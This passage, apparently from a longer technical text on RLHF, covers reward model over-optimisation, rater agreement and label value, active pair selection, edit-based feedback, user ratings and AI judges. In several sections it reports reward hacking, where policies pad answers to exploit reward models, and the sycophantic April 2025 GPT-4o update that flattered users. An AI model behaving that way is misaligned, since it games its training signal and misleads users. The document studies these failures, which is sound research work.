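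Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1 (both invented). The gold score peaks at 2.5 when $d$ is 5, then returns to its starting value when $d$ reaches 10. If better labels halved $\beta$, the gold score would keep rising until $d = 10$, where it would peak at 5. The real effect of data was less regular than this, but more labels did lead to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. In this setup, training on the same labels four times made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many labels improved it substantially.

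Some tasks need fewer than 2,000 labels. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned a backflip from 900 comparisons, but a language model's reward model has far more to learn than Hopper's did. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, so it would probably take more than 2,000 labels from real raters to train a reward model equally well.

To look for over-optimisation, Bai and colleagues split their human preference labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other to score it independently. The two models' scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher than the independent one did.

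Some newer methods, which train the policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

### When a small set beats a large one

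Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset less than 3% the size of Meta's. In May 2025, their best conventional reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model judges responses. Those scores were about ten percentage points above the previous best results. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge answers to scientific questions and software engineering experience to judge code. They could search the internet but could not use a language model.

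The comparison shows that a good reward model doesn't require a million labels. It doesn't isolate the effect of careful labelling, though, because the reward models started from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and a strong starting model needs fewer labels.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the 2026 study in which people judged responses to their own ChatGPT queries, is a more extreme example. It predicted when users like a chatbot to draw on stored personal details. It had a language model score the responses on a dozen features, then used 291 clear preferences to learn how much weight to give each feature. This method predicted users' choices 72.8% of the time, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of general-purpose reward models from 2025, averaged 58.8%. The small dataset gave better results because its labels addressed exactly this question and the language model that scored the responses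 had already learned a great deal.

Relevance had the same effect at Meta. On the company's own helpfulness test, the *Llama 2* reward model was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 53.8% for a public reward model from the Open Assistant project, barely above chance.

Weaker labels can still be useful. When Stiennon and colleagues left out judgements that raters had marked as uncertain, the reward model got worse. It had learned less from those labels than from confident ones, but they still helped. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the others didn't improve the model either. Care seems to help mainly before raters answer, when the team chooses the people, prompts and instructions.

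### Why labels go stale

Even a good set of labels becomes less useful as the policy learns from it. Suppose early summaries often contain invented facts. Raters mark these summaries down, the reward model learns to detect the errors, and the policy stops making them. The new summaries are accurate but padded, and hardly any of the existing labels compare a padded summary with a concise one. The reward model's scores for padded summaries are therefore unreliable, and if they are too high, the policy will learn to pad more.

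Bai and colleagues could see this because they collected labels in three stages. The first 86,000 pairs came from an early chat model. The next 54,000 came from a system that usually generated 16 responses and used a reward model to pick the best. The last 22,000 came from policies trained with RLHF, which the team updated about once a week.

Their final reward model, trained on all three kinds, predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on pairs from the first stage, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so the pairs a team needs labeled late in training are the hardest for both raters and reward models to judge.

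The team then tested whether fresh labels are more useful than old ones. They trained one policy on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. Because the datasets were the same size and the training settings were identical, the advantage must have come from which responses people had judged.

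This is why Lambert recommends on-policy data, meaning labels on outputs from the current model or a close relative. He adds that the need for such data is not well documented, although many technical reports are consistent with it. Meta collected its labels in 14 batches, averaging about 100,000 comparisons each. Collecting the same number of labels in one batch at the start would probably have produced a worse model.

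Old labels can still be used. Meta kept public preference data in its training mix and saw no harm from it, and Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on all the labels collected so far. Fresh labels can be too similar, because RLHF tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so Bai and colleagues showed raters outputs from several versions of the policy at once.

Collecting labels continuously, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries, keeps them as up to date as possible. But a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training could halt all three, and poor raters were hard to catch in time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was the better compromise.

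### What a 73% agreement rate implies

Raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, Ouyang and colleagues report. If every pair has one right answer and raters make mistakes independently, this figure is enough to work out how often each rater is right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability $a$,

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.726$$

which gives $a \approx 0.84$. A rater would therefore be wrong on about one pair in six.

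Where an error-free label would carry one bit, a label that is right with probability $a$ carries

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits, which is about 0.36 for the InstructGPT raters. It takes nearly three such labels to provide as much information as one perfect label. By the same rough conversion, the 2,000 error-free comparisons that Gao and colleagues needed to get above chance would correspond to about 5,600 human ones.

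Small changes in agreement make a large difference:

| Who agreed | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers with hired raters (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| OpenAI researchers, hardest pairs (Stiennon and colleagues) | 65% | 77% | 0.23 |
| InstructGPT raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| OpenAI researchers, easiest pairs (Stiennon and colleagues) | 80% | 89% | 0.49 |

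The hardest pairs in the table were two summaries from the same trained policy, which is the kind of pair raters compare in on-policy collection. A label on one of these pairs carries less than half as much information as a label on one of the easiest pairs, so a team that collects on-policy comparisons needs more labels to get the same amount of information.

The same calculation helps interpret a reward model's accuracy. InstructGPT's reward models predicted their own raters' choices 72.4% of the time, but because raters make errors, even a perfect judge would match their labels only 84% of the time. If the reward model's mistakes were independent of the raters', a 72.4% match would mean that it picked the right answer about 83% of the time, nearly as often as a single rater.

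### One rater on three pairs or three raters on one

An obvious remedy for errors is to ask three people and take the majority view. With raters who are right 84% of the time, the majority is right with probability

$$a^3 + 3a^2(1-a) \approx 0.93$$

and carries about 0.63 bits. But the same three judgements could have gone to three different pairs, at about the same cost, since each rater has to read a prompt and two responses either way.

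| Use of three judgements | Total information |
|---|---|
| One rater on each of three pairs | 1.07 bits |
| Three raters on one pair, recording how the vote split | 0.70 bits |
| Three raters on one pair, recording only the majority | 0.63 bits |

Three labels provide 70% more information when each is for a different pair than when all three are for the same pair and combined by majority vote. The three raters on a shared pair all agree about 59% of the time, and the third label then only confirms the first two. When they split two to one, the majority is right 84% of the time, the same as a single rater, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one.

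Most of the training pairs for both Stiennon and colleagues' reward models and InstructGPT's had one label. Repeated labels are still worth paying for in a test set, because a wrong label there counts against a model that was right. They also help a team find weak raters. Ziegler and colleagues collected five labels for each of 5% of their questions, which raised the total number of labels by only a fifth.

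### Testing the assumption

One test supports the assumption that raters make independent errors around one right answer. Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with the researchers equally often. Given those rates, the formula predicts that the majority vote of three raters should agree with a researcher 78% of the time, and the measured figure was 77%. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. This suggests that many disagreements over summaries are oversights that discussion can fix, though people who talk may also defer to one another.

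Collecting more labels doesn't correct errors that raters share. Bai and colleagues noticed that their raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, since few people clicked on them. If nobody checks the links, raters will agree with each other and all be wrong, and the formula will overestimate their accuracy. More labels from these raters would only reinforce the reward model's bias toward responses with links.

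Cleaning the data can also raise measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but they calculated it after removing outlying judgements and pairs on which raters differed widely, so it isn't comparable to InstructGPT's 72.6%.

Asking the same person twice also tests the assumption. The ten people who repeated their judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same response three days later in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The responses answered their own questions and drew on their own lives, so nobody was better placed to judge them. If each answer is a noisy report of a fixed preference, these people reported theirs correctly only about 80% of the time.

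With so few people and pairs, the true rate could easily be between the high fifties and the high seventies percent. A change from a preference to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch, which makes people look less consistent than they were. Even so, not all disagreement between raters is a difference of opinion, since some of it would remain if one person did all the rating.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that random wavering sometimes fails to average out, even over many labels. They examined two public datasets in which people rated single prompts or responses from 0 to 100, and looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person rated the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging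 a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0 for harmfulness.

The researchers call some of these answers "non-attitudes", a term from opinion research for answers people give when they have no opinion. People are unlikely to have a deep preference about a greeting, for example. In other cases, they seem to form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

In the harm ratings, the less consistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More labels from the same mix of people would not correct this bias.

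The 18.6% figure doesn't show that the original verdicts were wrong. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look more reliable than they are. Removing raters also leaves fewer votes per prompt, which makes a flip more likely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues' experience with dropping raters gives some reason to doubt it. The new study used ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side.

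### Disagreement that more labels can't remove

Some raters disagree because they want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. These raters can disagree even when each applies their own standard with perfect consistency.

An agreement rate alone can't distinguish differences in taste from error. The 72.6% for InstructGPT would arise if every rater made independent mistakes on one pair in six, or if nobody made mistakes but each pair divided people 84 to 16 by taste. Asking the same people again would separate the two explanations. If the cause were error, they would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, and if it were taste, they would never change their answers.

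In the second case, more labels make the majority vote more consistent but don't remove the disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a personal question, 40% prefer a gentle one, and each person's preference is stable. A majority vote of three random raters favours the blunt answer 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 raters favours it 98% of the time, but 40% of people still prefer the gentle answer.

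A reward model trained on the separate votes keeps some record of the split. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 vote becomes a gap in scores of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, much smaller than the gap for a unanimous vote. But training pushes the policy toward the highest score, so it will learn to give everyone the blunt answer unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents this.

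Standard data cleaning can hide disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgements were far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This is sensible if the aim is a clear training signal, but it also removes the pairs most likely to reveal a conflict of values.

When raters disagree, the number of raters can matter more than the number of labels. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data for Bai and colleagues' assistant. Another 100,000 labels from the same 20 people would have measured their preferences more precisely but revealed little about other people's. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions.

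Ouyang and colleagues tested how well preferences carry over from one set of raters to another. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training. The small drop suggests that the models didn't depend heavily on individual raters' quirks. The test reveals little about wider differences in values, because all the raters came from one team of about 40, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia who had passed the same screening test.

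Ouyang and colleagues accept that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. They also suggest models that can adapt to different groups' preferences, although such models would still affect people outside those groups. Either approach requires recording who gave each label and deciding whose preferences should count.

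## Getting more from each human judgement

A team that can't afford more labels can try to learn more from each one, by choosing carefully what to ask raters or by asking them for more than which response they prefer. It can also use free feedback from people who use its product.

### Asking about the pairs that models disagree on

If one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows it falling over, the reward model can probably predict the rater's answer, so paying for that answer teaches it little. Active query selection looks for pairs whose answers would teach the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues did this with an ensemble, a set of reward models that do the same job but differ slightly in training:

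1. Three reward models trained on the labels collected so far. Each had its own random draw from them, in which some labels appeared several times and others not at all.
2. The system sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show to raters.
3. Each reward model predicted which clip a rater would prefer in each pair.
4. The system sent raters the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.
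5. The new answers joined the other labels, and the process repeated.

Where labels are plentiful, the three models tend to make the same predictions. Where labels are scarce, the predictions depend more on which labels each model happened to get. These invented predictions show which pair the system would choose:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking against falling over | 97% | 95% | 96% | 0.0001 |
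| Two nearly identical walks | 50% | 52% | 48% | 0.0003 |
| Hopping against crawling | 90% | 50% | 10% | 0.107 |

The third pair goes to the rater because the models disagree about it. The second pair is close to 50% in every column, so the models all rate its two walks about equally good, and the rater's answer would be close to random.

The researchers compared this method with random selection, using error-free labels from a program. On some tasks, choosing the pairs with the most disagreement made the results worse. They called their method a crude approximation and said that, ideally, they would choose each query for the expected value of its information.

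Disagreement shows that the models can't predict the rater's choice, but that choice may not matter for training. For example, the models might disagree strongly about two clips of a robot lying on its back, but learning which clip is better won't help a policy that has already learned to walk. Three models also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, and the pairs they disagree on may all be similar.

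The most informative questions can be hard for people to answer, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Raters also agree less often on hard pairs, so a selection method that favours them has to make up for noisier answers. The survey still reports that selecting pairs by uncertainty often beats random selection in experiments.

### Pairing items as in a chess tournament

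Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared ways of choosing pairs in a simulation. They gave 100 items hidden values, had a program make noisy choices between them, and measured how closely each method's scores matched the hidden values. Three of the methods were:

- **Random pairs**, with scores from the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Borda-Copeland**, which compares every item with every other, 4,950 pairs in all, and scores each item by its number of wins.
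- **Swiss InfoGain**, which works in rounds like a Swiss chess tournament. The first round is random. After that, the software favours pairs whose result is hardest to predict.

Swiss InfoGain finds those pairs by estimating the probability $p$ that one item will win and calculating $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance, and 0.01 when it has a 99% chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information an answer gives about the gap in scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so one even match gives nearly as much information as three matches at 90%.

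Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs took more than 17,500 to beat it. Borda-Copeland clearly overtook it only after 15,000. (Another experiment in the paper has Swiss InfoGain beating a full set of 4,950 comparisons with only about 550, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,500.)

The sevenfold reduction is impressive, but it still leaves 17,500 comparisons, more than three times the number of different pairs that 100 items can form. Chatbot teams rarely need to rank 100 answers to one prompt so precisely. They need a reward model that can score answers no rater has seen, and the simulation didn't train one. It also didn't include any extra fatigue that human raters might feel when judging near-ties. As with LiRE, a team can't hand out all the questions at once.

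### Google DeepMind's tenfold saving

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues tested active selection on language model responses. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and the system chose two to compare. An ensemble of ten small networks estimated how uncertain the responses' scores were.

One method, infomax, chose the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. Another, double Thompson sampling, picked one of the ten networks at random and took the response it scored highest. It then kept drawing networks at random until one gave a different response the highest score. These two responses formed the pair, so each had some chance of being the best.

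Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept selecting pairs with uncertain scores, whether or not the labels helped to find the best responses. For example, it could use labels to measure exactly how bad a poor response was.

The follow-up, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), trained a larger model, Gemma 9B, and updated it after every batch of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the system used an ensemble of 100 small networks to choose a pair from 16 responses. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

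With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched standard training on 200,000. At 91 cents for a short chat comparison, that would cut the cost from $182,000 to about $18,000. The much larger figure in the paper's abstract, a thousandfold saving, is a projection:

| Labels with active selection | Labels for the same result without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 | 30,000 | Measured with simulated raters |
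| Under 20,000 | 200,000 | Measured with simulated raters |
| 1 million | 1 billion | Extrapolated from fitted curves |

The last row is right only if the curve for standard training still holds at 5,000 times as many labels as its largest run used.

Choosing which pairs to label also accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collected every label on the starting model's outputs, so the labels became less relevant as training changed the model. When Asghari and colleagues updated the model continuously but chose pairs at random, it did much better than with standard training. They also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through training.

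The new system again chose the pair with the most disagreement, a rule that had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. This rule may work better when the responses come from a model that keeps improving, because fewer questions are then about responses the model no longer gives. That is a guess, since the experiment didn't compare the two rules.

Both studies simulated human raters with large reward models trained on human preferences. The simulated raters made random errors in line with the Bradley-Terry formula. In the 2024 study, the simulator's scores agreed with people's choices on about 75% of held-out pairs. Simulated raters don't get tired, skim long answers or change their standards, so the savings with real raters could be smaller.

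### Experiments where random pairs did better

Other studies have found smaller savings or none. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) describes an algorithm that matched standard training with about half the labels. The algorithm used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also used DPO and found little or no gain from active selection. The selection method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Selection helped one small model, Gemma 2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The study tested only one selection method, on models with up to 7 billion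 parameters, and AI judges supplied the labels.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared more methods. They collected responses from 30 openly available models, chose one pair per prompt, and asked an AI judge which response was better. Then they used the labels both to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points:

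| How the pairs were chosen | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model against a small one, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

For fine-tuning, both methods DeepMind had tested did worse than choosing pairs at random. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong responses, which leaves DPO little contrast to learn from. Pairs with a large predicted gap between the responses worked much better. Fine-tuning on just 5,000 to 10,000 of them produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random pairs.

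The method in the last row uses no judgements and always labels the response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It produced the best fine-tuned model, though much of its lead came from one of the four tests. This suggests that DPO can benefit more from a clear contrast between responses than from a rater's answer. The same pairs gave the worst reward model, probably because they always came from the same two models and lacked variety.

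Melikidze and colleagues' result also seems to conflict with that of Oh and colleagues, who chose pairs with large gaps and gained little. One likely reason is that Oh and colleagues drew both responses from the same policy, and large gaps are rarer between such responses than between responses from 30 different models. A team considering active selection should therefore test it against random pairs in its own setup, measuring both the labels saved and the extra computing used.

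### Marking the good and bad parts

A rater who spends seven minutes comparing two long responses notices far more than which one is better. CH-Wang and colleagues asked raters to choose a winner, highlight the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a choice alone.

Raters marked 4.7 disliked passages per response on average. The researchers turned these into training pairs as follows:

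1. The language model that wrote the response received it back with the rater's comments and the source document.
2. It rewrote the first disliked passage and left the rest alone.
3. It then rewrote the next passage in the new version, and so on through the response.
4. Each version and the one before it became a training pair, with the later version marked as better.

If two responses have 4.7 disliked passages each, they give 9.4 such pairs. The rater's original choice brings the total to 10.4 pairs instead of one. At $30 an hour, the cost per pair falls from $3.49 to about 36 cents. But the extra pairs are not human comparisons, because nobody checks that each rewrite is an improvement. For example, fixing one sentence can make it clash with the next.

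The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Four people then compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, which gave these Elo ratings:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Plain choices between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
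| A sample of the step-by-step edits | 277 | 1620 |
| All the step-by-step edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

Models trained on the rewrites did improve. The last model scored 169 points higher than the one trained on plain choices, which means people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. The lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points.

Having more pairs helped little. Using all 1,303 edits instead of 277 added only 14 points, a difference well within chance, and using only the pair of original answer and final rewrite did almost as well. The benefit seems to come from showing the model a corrected version of its own answer. CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. They found that standard DPO could severely degrade the model when it trained on edits this small, so they used a variant.

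In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), the rater chooses between two clips and marks the moments in each that decided the choice. Training then encourages the reward model to rely on those moments. This sped up learning on simulated robotics tasks, but a program stood in for the human rater. Spoken explanations are harder to justify because they added so much time in *PERSONAJUDGE*.

### What a rater's speed reveals

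Response time is free to record, and people usually choose faster when they have a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold. A large gap in quality makes it build up quickly. In the model's own units, the predictions are:

| Gap in quality | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time to decide |
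|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Doubling the gap from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but halves the time taken to choose. Speed could therefore help measure strong preferences, where choices alone give little information about the size of the gap. Adding response times improved reward models in the paper's tests, which used synthetic and partly synthetic data.

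*ResponseRank* matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data when the response times were simulated. Real times from 227 crowdworkers who had compared chatbot responses didn't help, even after adjusting for differences between raters and in text length. Those workers had also answered questions about their reasons and the strength of their preferences, which may have obscured how long they took to choose.

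Agreement between raters was a better measure of preference strength. Using it in training raised accuracy on a broad test of reward models by 3 percentage points, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. However, each pair had four judgements, so 70 pairs would take 280 judgements, compared with 100 judgements for 100 pairs labelled once each. The method therefore saves money only if a team already pays for several raters per pair.

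### Feedback from ordinary users

Chatbot users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or choose between two answers when the product shows them side by side. They have already written the prompt and want to read the answer, so the company pays no wages for that time. Users can also provide far more judgements than a labelling contract can buy. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If one in a thousand had given a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company would have collected 500,000 judgements in a week. Buying that many at 91 cents each would cost $455,000.

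These judgements differ from paid ones in ways that collecting more of them can't correct. Users choose when to respond, so people with strong reactions are probably overrepresented. Users aren't told to check facts, and they often asked because they didn't know the answer. They can tell immediately whether an answer is pleasant, but may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good. Offering two answers doesn't solve this, since a user may still choose the more flattering one.

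### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, showed how much this can matter. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and by that Sunday saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

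OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards already used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

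A small change in the weight of each signal can have a large effect, because training pushes the policy towards whichever answer scores highest. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9 (all invented):

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 |

At 20%, training favours honesty. At 30%, it favours flattery, although neither the users nor the answers have changed.

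OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. It also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side choices, so it shared the bias of the new training signal. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

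The episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only those ratings. It also described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before releases, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

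## Replacing raters with AI feedback and automatic checks

A language model can compare two responses for a few cents, and on some tasks a program can check the answer without a comparison. Developers of open models now use both methods, and many of the people who used to compare responses now write tasks and grading criteria.

### How a judge model labels a pair

Researchers call a language model that does a rater's job a judge model, and they call its labels AI feedback. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, labelled pairs of summaries like this:

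1. The prompt opens with instructions, such as a definition of a good summary.
2. The original text and the two summaries follow, numbered 1 and 2.
3. The judge model writes a short explanation of which summary is better.
4. The software adds this explanation to the prompt and ends it with "Preferred Summary=". It then reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "1" and "2" as the next word.
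5. The software repeats the process with the summaries in reverse order and averages the two results.

The last step is needed because judge models often favour one position regardless of the text in it. Suppose a model gives summary A a 70% chance when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The model leans strongly towards the first position and only slightly towards A. Averaging the two figures cancels the position bias and gives A 55%.

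Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model, showing each pair in both orders. The largest picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. The largest matched human raters' choices 78% of the time, compared with 63% for the smallest. Having the largest model write 16 varied explanations and averaging the results took more computation but lowered the match to between 73% and 76%.

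The averaged probability can be used directly in the loss function for reward models. In the example, $\mu_A$ is 0.55 and $\mu_B$ is 0.45, so the label shows that A is preferred, but only slightly.

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to build a Chinese dataset of more than 260,000 comparisons. Their judge models saw both responses and scored each for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, again in both orders. The researchers had first tried showing one response at a time, but the models often gave similar responses identical scores. Human scores have the same weakness, which is a reason to use pairs even with AI judges, which don't get tired.

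Three doctoral students also labelled 300 of the pairs. They agreed with each other 77% to 80% of the time and with GPT-4 79% to 89% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with five other language models 92% to 95% of the time. Judge models may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is right.

### Constitutional AI

AI feedback for training chatbots began at Anthropic with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an assistant to be harmless using 16 written principles and no human labels about harm. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...".

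The researchers had several aims besides saving human effort. They expected AI systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks, and wanted methods of supervision that would still work as that happened. Their earlier assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions, and they wanted one that would explain its objections. They hoped to make the goals of training easier to inspect by writing them as a short list of principles, since nobody can summarise tens of thousands of labels. They also wanted to be able to change the goals without collecting a new set of labels.

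Training had two stages. In the first, a helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model produced pairs of responses, and a judge model chose the less harmful one in each pair, again according to a randomly chosen principle.

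This gave 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the 135,296 labels for helpfulness, more than 40% of the total. The reward model was trained on both sets.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels about harm, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison was somewhat unfair, because the human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions had probably led raters to reward evasion. The crowdworkers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that engaged with the question. An assistant trained on new human labels collected under those instructions might have done better, but collecting them would have taken time. A team that uses AI feedback can rewrite a principle and run the judge again.

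Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than training on its bare choices. But when the judge reasoned step by step first, nearly all its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a score gap of about 4.6, compared with 0.4 for a 60% preference. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Even with it, too much training led some versions of the assistant to tell users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts.

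### Six cents against 67 cents

Because Anthropic's experiment mixed human and AI labels, it couldn't show how well AI labels work alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds directly and estimated the price of each. For one pair of summaries, the judge model reads 830 tokens and writes 61, and does this twice:

$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.06$$

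These were OpenAI's list prices for GPT-4 in September 2023, although the labels in the experiments came from PaLM 2. For the human label, the researchers took the price of Google Cloud's labelling service, about $0.11 for every 50 words, and assumed that a rater reads 304 words:

$$\frac{304}{50} \times \$0.11 \approx \$0.67$$

The human label therefore costs almost 12 times as much. The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge model. Still, $0.67 is fairly close to the 91 cents estimated earlier for a short chat comparison.

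The saving is larger for longer texts. Suppose two responses and their source document total 2,300 tokens, which a person could read in roughly seven minutes, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, running the judge twice costs about three cents. One rater's wages for a seven-minute comparison were $3.49, more than 100 times as much.

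To compare the results, Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels for each of three tasks. People then judged the outputs:

| What people judged | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
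| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers, so neither had a clear lead. AI labels were clearly better for harmlessness. On summaries, much of both policies' advantage over the starting model came from writing longer summaries.

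Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, with 74% accuracy against 79% on summaries. Some of this gap was to be expected, because the test labels came from the same raters as the human training labels. But the lower accuracy didn't lead to a worse policy.

Lee and colleagues also note that their best judge agreed with human raters 78% of the time, while human raters agree with each other 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favors the judge because it was tested only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident.

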